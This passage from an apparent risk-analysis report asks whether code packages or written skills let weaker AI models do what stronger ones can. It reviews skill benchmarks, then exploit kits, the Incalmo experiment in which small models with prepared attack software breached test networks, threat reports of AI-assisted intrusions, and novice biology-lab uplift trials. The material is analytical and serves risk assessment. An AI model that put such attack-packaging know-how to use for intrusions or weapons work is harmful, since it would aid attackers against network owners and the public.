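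When four models, including Claude Opus 5, used the written skills, their average adherence ranged from 26.2% for Llama-3.1-8B to 54.0% for the best model. All four reached 100% with programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, and 96.4% to 100% with programs compiled by GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6-Sol.

Improving the text helped much less. GPT-4o's adherence was 32.6% with the original skills. GEPA, which revises instructions in response to feedback, raised it to 37.2% after 45 trials aimed directly at adherence. With SkVM, which adapts skills to a particular model's weaknesses, it was 31.7%. Comparing code with improved text gives stronger evidence for code than comparing it with the original text alone, but the test covered only one model.

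Adherence is also the measure on which a program should do best, because a program can force a step to happen whether or not the model does that step well. GPT-5 judged every requirement from the record of the run and the program's code. Experts had reviewed the lists of requirements, but Dantanarayana and colleagues don't describe a similar review of GPT-5's verdicts.

Llama-3.1-8B's perfect scores are especially surprising. Opus 5 built 83.7% of the requirements into the structure of its programs and left the rest as written instructions to the model. Llama must have followed all of those instructions, and made every judgment well enough to pass GPT-5's grading, in 99 runs. Either the judgments were easy or GPT-5 graded them leniently.

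The programs reduced total token use by 21% to 45% for three of the models. Llama used 2.13 times as many tokens with the programs as with the written skills, because it had often stopped before finishing the written procedure. Lower token use by a weak model can therefore mean that it left the work unfinished.

#### Completing the task

SkillsBench gives better evidence of success, because its own checkers test the finished work. Dantanarayana and colleagues compiled its skills with Opus 5 and scored each model by the average share of checks it passed per task. Scores were higher with the compiled skills than with the written ones, by 35.7 percentage points for GPT-4o, 34.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, 20.8 for Opus 5 and 3.5 for GLM-5.2.

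These gains don't show whether Llama caught up with the stronger models, because the paper's text doesn't give the scores behind them. Compilation raised Llama's score by 13.3 points more than Opus 5's, narrowing the gap between them by that amount. Llama with the programs could match Opus 5 with written skills only if it started no more than 34.1 points behind. Llama must have scored at least 34.1% with the programs, since its starting score can't have been negative. That score includes partial credit, so it isn't comparable with the pass rates that Li and colleagues reported for the same benchmark.

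The small gain for GLM-5.2 is hard to explain. Opus 5 usually used a program to run a whole procedure, while GLM-5.2 sometimes called the programs piece by piece and did more of the coordination itself. But GPT-4o also did this, and it gained the most of the four models.

### SkillCraft: exchanging programs between models

Most of these experiments use only one model to write the programs, so they can't show how much that model's ability matters. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) had four models write programs and then exchange them. Its benchmark has 126 tasks in which an agent repeats similar steps for several items, such as collecting facts about five dog breeds.

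When each model wrote its own programs, the stronger ones generally saved more tokens. GPT-5.2 used 79% fewer and MiniMax-M2.1 only 11% fewer. Chen and colleagues therefore call skills a "capability amplifier". The exchange of programs gave a different picture. They took eight of the hardest tasks and tested every combination of author and user among Claude, Gemini, GLM and MiniMax models:

- With Claude's programs, all four models completed all eight tasks and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens.
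- With MiniMax's programs, the effect ranged from 18% fewer tokens to 48% more.
- Claude used 69.2% fewer tokens with Gemini's programs, while Gemini used only 14.8% fewer with its own.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the ability of the model that writes a program matters more than the ability of the model that uses it. This fits the case for having strong models write programs, and suggests that the "amplifier" effect arises partly because weaker models write worse programs. However, the models that wrote the programs did so while working on the same tasks. All four models were also fairly capable already. Even GLM-4.7, the weakest on hard tasks, completed 57% of them without any skills. The exchange shows that good programs work for different capable models, but not that they let a weak model do something new.

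SkillCraft also tested programs that call other programs, and GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%. In one failure, a program that looked up dog breeds returned an empty field for a rare breed. A second program crashed when it tried to process the field, so a third, which was supposed to compile the whole encyclopedia, also failed. Individual calls in this test often ran without errors 95% to 99% of the time, but tasks could still fail.

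### Skillware: code against no skill at all

*Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (Peilivanidis, 2026) makes the strongest claim for code, that models with 3 to 8 billion parameters "consistently outperform unequipped frontier models" on complex work when they use Skillware. Skillware is a library of skills from Peilivanidis's company, ARPA Hellenic Logical Systems, and is separate from Fan and Lan's paper of the same name.

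A Skillware skill is what this report calls a mixed skill. It contains tested Python code, a strict description of its inputs, written instructions and sometimes reference data. The model chooses a skill and fills in the inputs, and the code rejects any that don't fit the description. The code also requires explicit confirmation for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

The company also made the benchmark, in which 23 models attempted 16 tasks each, with and without Skillware. These are some of the results:

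| Model | Without Skillware | With Skillware |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 13 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Gemma 4 31B with Skillware passed only two more tasks than Claude Sonnet 5 without it. The tables of pass rates include no model with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Llama 4 Maverick, which had the largest gain, has about 400 billion parameters in total, though the paper describes it as a small model.

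The evidence for truly small models is a composite score. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rises from 56 to 88 with Skillware, while Claude Sonnet 5 scores 80 without it. A quarter of the score depends on following rules, such as asking for confirmation, and another quarter on efficiency. Skillware's code enforces the confirmations and saves the model from writing its own scripts, so the score reflects these product features as well as completed work.

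#### Two different baselines

The paper gives two average pass rates for models without Skillware, both apparently for the same 368 runs. The main results table has 81.5%, rising to 91.6% with Skillware, a gain of about 10 points. A separate analysis has 58.2%, rising to 91.8%, a gain of almost 34 points. Peilivanidis doesn't explain the difference.

The separate analysis also includes models that received ready-made functions without Skillware's input checks, confirmations and other features. They passed 71.4% of the time, which is 13 points above the 58.2% baseline but 10 points below the 81.5% baseline. It is therefore unclear from the paper how much of the benefit came from the code itself.

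Neither baseline includes a written skill. The models without Skillware had to write their own scripts, so the benchmark compares using Skillware's code with having no skill. Peilivanidis argues that text skills fail completely on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but never tests this. Skills helped every model in SkillsBench, so Skillware's advantage would probably be smaller in a fair test against written skills.

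### What a good program leaves to the model

#### Choosing the program

A library of working code can lower a model's success rate if its functions overlap. When Guo and colleagues skipped the stage that merges similar pieces, they got 43 overlapping functions for the household tasks instead of five. GPT-4o's success rate was 96.3% with no functions, 99.3% with the five and 53.0% with the 43. With all 43, it often called the wrong version of a function or went back to doing long sequences of actions itself. In contrast, Cai and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 picked the right program 95% of the time when each program solved a clearly different kind of problem.

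Weaker models may also use programs when they shouldn't. Chen and colleagues observed that stronger models used a saved program only where it helped, while weaker ones more rigidly followed the instruction to use programs.

#### Supplying the inputs

Even a strong model can give a program the wrong inputs by doing part of the program's work first. In the bracket problems, GPT-4 with the program scored 87.5%, below GPT-3.5's 92.2%, because it sometimes closed some of the brackets before passing them to the program.

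Peilivanidis reports a similar problem when models get Skillware's code with only a very short description of each skill. The models dropped the first zero from British company numbers, turning 08472910 into 8472910, and left out required confirmations. Written guidance at the right moment prevented these errors. A script skill for a weak model may therefore need more text about the inputs than one for a strong model, even though the code is the same. The program could also restore the missing zero itself, which would fix that error for every model.

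#### Making the remaining judgments

A compiled program can ensure that the model answers a question, but not that it answers correctly. As in the made-up procedure with 20 steps, a weak model still does worse than a strong one on the steps left to the model, and better code for the other steps cannot close that gap. The skill's author has to find a way for code to make those judgments too, or at least to detect wrong ones.

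The model that writes the program also needs to know how to do the task. Guo and colleagues point out that their method may not work in fields where even the best models rarely succeed, because it learns only from successes. SIGIL doesn't need past successes, but it does need a written procedure that covers the necessary steps. It leaves any step that the procedure doesn't explain to the model that runs the program.

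## Computer attacks: the record of packaged tools, experiments and incident reports

Code can carry out almost every step of a break-in to a computer network, so a programmer can in principle package the attack for users who know far less than the programmer does. Criminals and security testers were making such packages for people before AI agents existed. In test networks, a similar package let small AI models do what larger models could not do without it. Reports of real attacks are harder to apply to weak models because they mostly describe people using strong ones.

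### Attack packages before AI agents

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something the program's owner did not allow. Writing one takes detailed knowledge of the program. Three kinds of product spare the user this work:

- An exploit framework, such as Metasploit, is a library of tested attack modules. The user picks a module and names a target. Professional testers use frameworks to check their clients' networks.
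- An exploit kit, which criminals sell or rent to each other, bundles attacks on common software such as web browsers.
- Rented ransomware gives its customers finished software for locking a victim's files, in return for a fee or a share of the ransom.

All three work like script skills for people, and they too leave some steps to the user. A customer who rents ransomware, for example, still needs a way into the victim's network. AI can also help write the package. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes a case of someone selling AI-generated ransomware as a service, which buyers can use without any AI of their own.

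Attackers use what these packages contain. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?*, a 2013 study, compared flaws that had demonstration code in a public database with flaws targeted by exploit kits, and checked both against attacks recorded by the security company Symantec. Inclusion in an exploit kit was a much better sign that attackers were using a flaw than public demonstration code, which was unreliable.

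*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) examined exploit packages on a criminal market. Attackers had used 93% of the critical flaws traded there and 62% of the others. Attacks were more likely when a package attracted more activity on the market, with the odds tripling for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of activity.

Those shares are very high. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) found recorded attacks on only 921 of 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018, or 3.7%. But a package's sellers choose which flaws to include, and they have a strong incentive to choose ones that customers want to attack.

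### Whether published exploit code leads to more attacks

The same problem affects research on exploit code that anyone can download. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study by Householder and colleagues, who found such code for only 3,164 of 75,807 flaws, about 4%. Half of it appeared within two days, but the average was 91 days because some appeared much later.

In some cases, attackers clearly used published code. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites a news report that the exploit kit RIG added an attack on an Internet Explorer flaw after demonstration code for it was published. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* also summarizes a study by Bilge and Dumitras, which found that the volume of attacks on a flaw rose by up to 100,000 times after the flaw was disclosed. The study used records from 11 million computers and covered 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in secret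 for 312 days on average.

That increase followed the disclosure of the flaw, which gives attackers a description of it and often a fix to study. Working exploit code is published separately, often within two days of disclosure, so it is hard to tell whether the disclosure or the code caused the increase.

Other evidence suggests that many attacks don't depend on public code. The same paper cites research by Charrier and Weiner on 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers are known to have used. Attackers used 97 of them before a fix was available. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) tracked flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, following them until October 2026. It describes public code and real attacks as "only loosely linked", because attackers never use many of the flaws that have public code, and many attacks use unpublished code.

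Even a strong correlation between code and attacks would not show that one causes the other, because an attractive flaw draws both. A flaw in widely used software that gives an attacker full control interests researchers, who publish code for it, and criminals, who would attack it anyway. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws of two kinds, and that publishing code has no effect on attacks:

| Kind of flaw | Number | Share with public code | Share attacked |
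|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 100 | 50% | 30% |
| Other | 900 | 2% | 1% |

In this made-up example, attackers use 22% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of those without it. Someone who didn't know which flaws were attractive to attackers might conclude that publishing code makes an attack more than eight times as likely.

A better study would count attacks on a flaw just before and after exploit code for it came out, and compare them with attacks on similar flaws that had no such code. But the date of the first attack is often unknown. Charrier and Weiner note that organizations rarely publish it, or give only the month or quarter.

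The observational record therefore shows only that attackers use finished packages heavily, and that they attack the flaws those packages exploit far more than flaws with only demonstration code. This would be expected if finished code helps people who cannot turn a demonstration into a working attack themselves, but the sellers' choice of flaws could produce the same pattern.

### Incalmo: small models with prepared attack software

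An experiment avoids this selection problem because the researchers decide who gets the package. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without a layer of prepared attack software. The researchers built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 computers, all with known flaws and no defenders. The models' goal was to steal important data or take control of important machines.

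Without the Incalmo software layer, a model wrote its own commands, following a prompt written with the help of a security expert. With Incalmo, the model only chose among five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or copying data out of it. Ordinary software then worked out the detailed commands and ran them. Other programs kept track of what the attack had found and suggested routes through the network.

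Singer and colleagues gave each system five attempts per network. They counted a network as a success if at least one attempt obtained at least one important item:

| Setup | Networks with a success |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Incalmo | 37 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 typing its own commands | 3 of 40 |
| Smaller models with Incalmo | 9 of 10 |
| Larger models typing their own commands | 2 of 10 |
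| Ten models with 19 separate low-level actions | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with AI agents replacing all the task software | 0 of 3 |

This definition of success is generous, but Sonnet 4 with Incalmo met it fairly reliably, succeeding in all five attempts on 28 of the 40 networks. It obtained every important item on only nine networks.

Singer and colleagues compared small and large models on ten of the networks, using one of each size from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also ran Incalmo with ten models from these companies on the same networks, and each succeeded on six to nine of them. In a simulation of the 2017 Equifax data breach, the small Claude Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo took the data from every database, while Sonnet 4 without Incalmo got a single file.

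Small models did badly without Incalmo. Anthropic, which worked with Carnegie Mellon University on the project, summarized tests of an earlier version of the software on six models. None of them completed an attack on any of ten networks without it. Sonnet 3.5 stole one file and did better than Haiku 3.5.

If passing means succeeding on at least six of the ten networks, all ten models pass with Incalmo, and none of the larger models passes without it. Incalmo is therefore a strong substitute in this test, because it lowered the minimum capability needed to pass from above that of the best model tested to below that of the weakest of the ten.

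However, all ten were commercial models that their makers could monitor or withdraw. Singer and colleagues also tried open models, which anyone can download and run privately, but got no meaningful results. In the tests without Incalmo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek models did not follow instructions and could not issue commands correctly. So in 2025 these attacks still required more capable models than the open ones, although open models have since improved a great deal.

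#### Why small scripts were not enough

Singer and colleagues also studied how models failed when they typed their own commands. Between 47% and 90% of the commands were irrelevant to the goal, and the models carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. Incalmo's software directly addresses the incorrect execution, and it makes irrelevant commands less likely because it gives the model fewer and larger choices.

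One variant of the system gave the models 19 separate low-level actions, much like the ones Incalmo's own software uses to carry out the high-level tasks. None of the ten models succeeded on any network. They had working code for each step, but they failed because they still had to select and order the steps.

This is an exception to the pattern in ordinary tasks, where functions that models wrote for whole tasks often didn't fit new tasks and smaller functions worked better. Experts wrote Incalmo's high-level tasks to consult a record of the current network, so the same task can work on networks it wasn't designed for.

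Caldera, an automated attack system with over 1,000 actions but no language model, failed on the ten networks and frequently attacked its own machine. In attacks using Incalmo, the language model decided what to do next. When AI agents based on Sonnet 3.5 replaced all of Incalmo's task software, the attacks failed on all three networks tested. When an agent replaced only one part, the attacks could still succeed on all three, depending on which part it replaced.

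Most of the remaining failures with Incalmo were planning failures. Some models stopped after obtaining one item, even though they could have queried the software for further routes. In one attempt, Haiku 3.5 attacked the same 15 servers twice, which added 35 minutes. On the three networks where Sonnet 4 never succeeded, it did not seem to take into account that a scan can give different results from different places in a network.

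The test conditions also favored the package. No one was trying to detect or stop the attacks, and Anthropic notes that some of Incalmo's tools were built with these test networks in mind. On a real network, the tools would fit less well, and a small model would have more to work out for itself.

#### Newer models need the package less

Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic on a later test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a minority of the networks without any custom toolkit. In the Equifax simulation, it recognized a publicly known flaw, wrote its own exploit, and stole all the personal data using only standard open-source tools.

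Anthropic compared three setups on this kind of task. Sonnet 3.5 without Incalmo gave up before finding any targets. With Incalmo, it completed this first stage in seconds. Sonnet 4.5 took about two minutes without Incalmo, so it could do the work for which the older model had needed the software.

The strongest models of 2026 have gone further. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. CyberScoop reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. These networks had no defenders either.

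None of these tests gave an attack package to a small current model. They show that the strongest models stop needing a package as they improve, but not how weak a model can be and still carry out an attack with one. Stronger models also make good packages easier to produce, since a model that can write its own exploits can write them for weaker models to use. Rerunning the Incalmo experiment with the small open models of 2026 would test the danger most directly.

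### Low-skilled attackers in threat reports

Reports from AI companies and cloud providers describe attacks outside the laboratory. Most examine whether AI makes up for a person's lack of skill. A package that makes up for a model's lack of skill could have the same effect, but only a report that separates the contributions of the tools, the model and the person can provide evidence of this.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the most useful case. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect the edges of company networks, in over 55 countries. The devices' owners had left login pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login check. AWS saw no use of flaws in the devices.

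AWS rates the attacker's technical ability as low to medium. The attacker used well-known open-source tools for much of the work inside the victims' networks. At least two commercial AI services wrote additional programs and detailed attack plans, with estimates of time and chances of success.

These plans were written procedures for a person, and they worked about as well as a written skill does for a weak model. The commands were accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan. They couldn't debug a failed exploit or find another method, and largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. When a target had better defenses, the attacker usually moved on to an easier one.

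Written instructions achieved more when an AI agent carried them out. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case reported by Google. An attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. The instructions let the AI manage the search for weak systems and fix problems as they arose. The article does not name the model, so it is unclear whether a weaker one could have followed the same instructions.

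Attackers can also download complete agent systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) found that several operations used public attack frameworks such as PentAGI, or versions of them. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports on another such system. Some attackers write agent skills in the ordinary sense. In a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted, the person in charge stepped in mainly to edit the skills that directed the agents.

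The division of labor differs from case to case. The last row below comes from Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, who also work at Anthropic:

| Case | Prepared tools or text | The model | The person |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate break-ins | open-source attack tools | wrote plans and extra programs | ran the tools, but could not adapt when plans failed |
| Six-hour credential theft | agent instructions | built the system, ran it and fixed errors | had broken into the cloud account that hosted it |
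| French-speaking activist, 2026 | a public agent framework | helped write a new exploit and a search engine for stolen records | chose political targets and used stolen access to AI |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | open-source tools connected to Claude Code | found weaknesses, broke in and moved between systems | built the setup, set goals and directed the final theft |

The FortiGate attacker is the only one in the table whom the evidence clearly shows to be unskilled. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, and Anthropic describes the case as AI turning a minor attacker into an advanced one. But the activist also built a custom scanning program, and it is unclear how much of that work the activist did personally. The espionage group needed considerable knowledge to build its setup, though someone who copied it would need less.

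Anthropic says that people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. Much of this work takes little technical knowledge. Google identifies the cost of access to the best models, and of the computing power to run them, as another obstacle. A package that worked with a small model would lower both that cost and the skill required.

#### Skill and risk in 832 banned accounts

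The largest set of cases comes from Guru and colleagues, who analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used AI to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which is the kind of work that Incalmo automates.

Each account got a risk score that combined the attacker's intent and skill, the help the model could give and the possible damage. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in that score. According to ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted to actors*, the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled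 about 20.

This fits the idea that AI makes up for missing skill, but there are other explanations. Claude graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools, which may be a poor measure when the model does most of the work. The score also measures how dangerous an account's activity looked, and an unskilled person can ask for a dangerous attack that then fails.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

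### What incident reports cannot show

Threat reports cover attacks that somebody noticed and thought worth describing. Anthropic states that its September cases are notable examples, not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because they had enough detail to classify what the attackers did. An unskilled person who gave up after an hour would probably leave too little detail, and a skilled attacker might never get caught. Leaving out both groups could make skill look less important than it is.

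Because failed attempts are missing, we also can't calculate a success rate. If 20 unskilled people used agents to break into companies last year, the success rate would be 80% if 25 had tried and 0.08% if 25,000 had. The FortiGate case is unusual because the attacker left plans and notes on an open server, where AWS could read about the failures too, but cases found this way overrepresent careless attackers.

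The reports also lack a comparison group showing how the same attacker would have done with the open-source tools alone. People broke into devices with weak passwords before AI could help them. AWS's inference that the campaign would once have needed a larger and more skilled team is plausible, but it is based on the number and variety of programs, not on a measurement.

The most important gap in threat reports concerns weak models. An AI company can see how people use its own models, but it has no record of someone running a small open model at home with a downloaded attack package. Investigators might find traces of the attack, but they may not be able to tell which model chose the steps. The absence of such cases from threat reports is therefore weak evidence that they don't occur.

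The reports also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. In November, it published a report titled *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* and a companion post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*. The post promotes Google's defensive product, and cloud providers and AI companies generally have a commercial interest in how serious the threat appears.

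### Patches and defenders

Attack packages stop working sooner than most other software. An exploit fails on a system once its owner has fixed the flaw, so the package works on fewer targets every month. The FortiGate attacker repeatedly noted failures because the owners had patched the services or closed the connections that the attack needed, or because the flaw did not affect their version. Someone who can't repair the package has to find a target on which it still works.

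But owners are often slow to install fixes. The attackers in the Equifax breach used a flaw that had been public for two months. Software updates also don't fix weak passwords, which were enough for 600 break-ins. And the maker of a package can keep updating it, as the makers of exploit frameworks do, so the user needs no more skill than before.

Strong models can speed up this maintenance. In the Russian espionage operation, agents tested whether security products could detect the group's malware, and changed and rebuilt any that was detected until the products no longer caught it. Restrictions on strong models may still limit attacks that rely on packages for weak ones, because somebody has to keep those packages working. These restrictions protect less if a few capable authors can supply many users.

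Defenders can use the same packages to test their own networks. A successful Incalmo attack took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model use, while teams of human testers are expensive and hard to find. Singer and colleagues published the code partly for this reason. They argue that such tools have often helped defenders more than attackers, but their experiment had no defenders and so did not test this claim.

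AI can also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* points out that attackers can't exploit such a flaw once it is fixed. But the fix protects only the owners who install it, and an attacker with a cheap automated package can search thousands of networks for ones without it.

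## Laboratory work: trials with novices and studies of unwritten know-how

Code can carry out nearly every step of a computer attack, but in biology and chemistry most of the procedure is text that a person has to carry out by hand. A beginner who follows a published method with an AI model's help is in much the same position as a weak model with a written skill. Some sociologists and historians have argued for decades that text helps such a person much less than it seems to.

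### Know-how that nobody writes down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners have but their written procedures do not convey. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since few riders can explain how they do it.

Physics Today quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A better author can add knowledge that people haven't written down yet, as Lan and colleagues did with the steps that strong models take unprompted, but no written skill will contain knowledge that nobody can put into words.

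In the early 1970s, Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser and found that none succeeded from published descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built the laser. He studied only a small number of laboratories, and the most determined groups may also have sought the most contact.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, extended the argument to a much larger project. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and studied the history of several weapons programs. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the study, MacKenzie writes that the early plans for Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, provided for only 38 scientists and assistants because leading physicists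 thought the design would be easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people.

Countries that tried to copy the bomb also had trouble. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi write that a spy gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in 1945. Soviet designers still took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. But the Soviet Union also had to produce the plutonium, which took a massive effort after the war, so the delay does not show how far the description fell short.

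The same article reports that American laboratories had put much of their understanding into simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, yet the designers insisted that these programs did not replace human judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that someone willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, so their argument is stronger for copying a sophisticated design than for building a crude one.

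Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main case is a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and another site had to produce. The production site received extensive written procedures and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until the designers came to work with them. Production took five years. Even after the designers had filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, adapting the procedure to the new site took three more years of testing, and the result differed from the original.

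The readers in this case had a detailed text and a dedicated plant, so their difficulty is better evidence than a beginner's failure would be. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives two reasons for it. First, a procedure suits the place where it was written, and water, equipment and local expertise differ elsewhere. Scripts have this problem of misfit too. Second, no single person holds all the necessary know-how. Some belongs to individuals, some exists only in a team that works together, and some lies in how an organization arranges its work. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she adds that secrecy makes it harder for a covert program to spread knowledge among its own members.

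These cases concern whole weapons programs, which are much harder to carry out than a single laboratory task. Most are decades old, and they come from a time when a reader could not watch a video of an unfamiliar technique or ask an AI model why an experiment had failed.

### The case that instructions now convey more

Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded the tacit knowledge barrier. Others think AI has eroded it much further. 80,000 Hours titled part of its interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier", and AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* makes a similar case.

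Much of the evidence comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

Models also help beginners with such questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices scored 27.7% on the same test with models and 5.1% with only the internet. Across all the study's tests, which people took on computers, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is a ratio of about 3.4, while the study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The novices still did much worse on the virology questions than the latest models did alone, so they missed much of what the models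 could offer.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this side defines tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that people could write down. A written test can measure only that part, not what Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, calls muscle memory and sense memory, which people in laboratories learn from mentors. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that someone who lacks basic knowledge of the field can't tell when a model's advice is wrong.

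A made-up procedure makes the disagreement more precise. It has ten steps, and each one needs both a correct instruction and competent execution. These are the chances of completing all ten without a mistake:

| | Novice, whose hands succeed on 90% of steps | Expert or robot, 99% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of instructions are right | 12% | 32% |
| All instructions are right | 35% | 90% |

If text and models can only correct the instructions, the novice can't do better than 35%. To reach 90%, the novice's manual skill must improve as well. The two sides disagree about whether explanations, videos and answers to questions can improve that skill without a teacher in the room.

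### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with biology work in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet without AI. Both groups first received four hours of training in using models. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

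The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Participants received a goal for each task but no procedure, and they could try each task as often as they liked. They had to find or generate a procedure, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and work out how to use the equipment. The trial therefore compares two ways of getting instructions, and doesn't test what a novice can do with a complete procedure written by an expert.

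The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus:

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the cell task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell task, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

So few people finished that the main result is very uncertain. The group with models succeeded 0.79 times as often, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling of it.

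Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had expected 12% and 27%, which would have meant about 9 people finishing without models and 21 with them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey that collected these forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts.

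Models probably helped with growing cells. Participants who had access to models succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. The difference in success rates among all participants narrowly missed statistical significance, even in a one-sided test for a benefit (P = 0.059). It was significant among those who attended regularly, but leaving out the others makes the two groups less comparable.

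The group with models also got further in the work. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and that group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one of the DNA task. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis of all the tasks together and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

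#### What the results say about tacit knowledge

More than half of the people without models learned to grow cells with no teacher or supplied procedure, a result that may matter as much for the debate about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find this task hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people usually learn from a mentor.

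Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations convey these skills better than written answers. If so, some knowledge missing from written procedures can be passed on without a teacher in person, but a folder of text is a poor way to do it. But the ratings don't measure how much YouTube raised participants' success.

Heavier use of models did not predict success with the cells, and 40% of participants with access never uploaded a picture of their work. Participants with access became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that models were helping them, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

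### Failures of advice and failures of hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many participants had gone wrong before the manual work began. They and their colleagues at the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND read the participants' conversations with the models and the laboratory notebooks. Their finding makes the low completion rates weaker evidence than they seem that manual skill is the main obstacle.

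They looked at the DNA task, which started with choosing the right parts from a supplied set. This requires comparing sequences on a computer and no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 participants who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several parts, only some of which were right, and later used the wrong ones. This is the corrected count for the group with models:

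| Stage | Participants |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right parts in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
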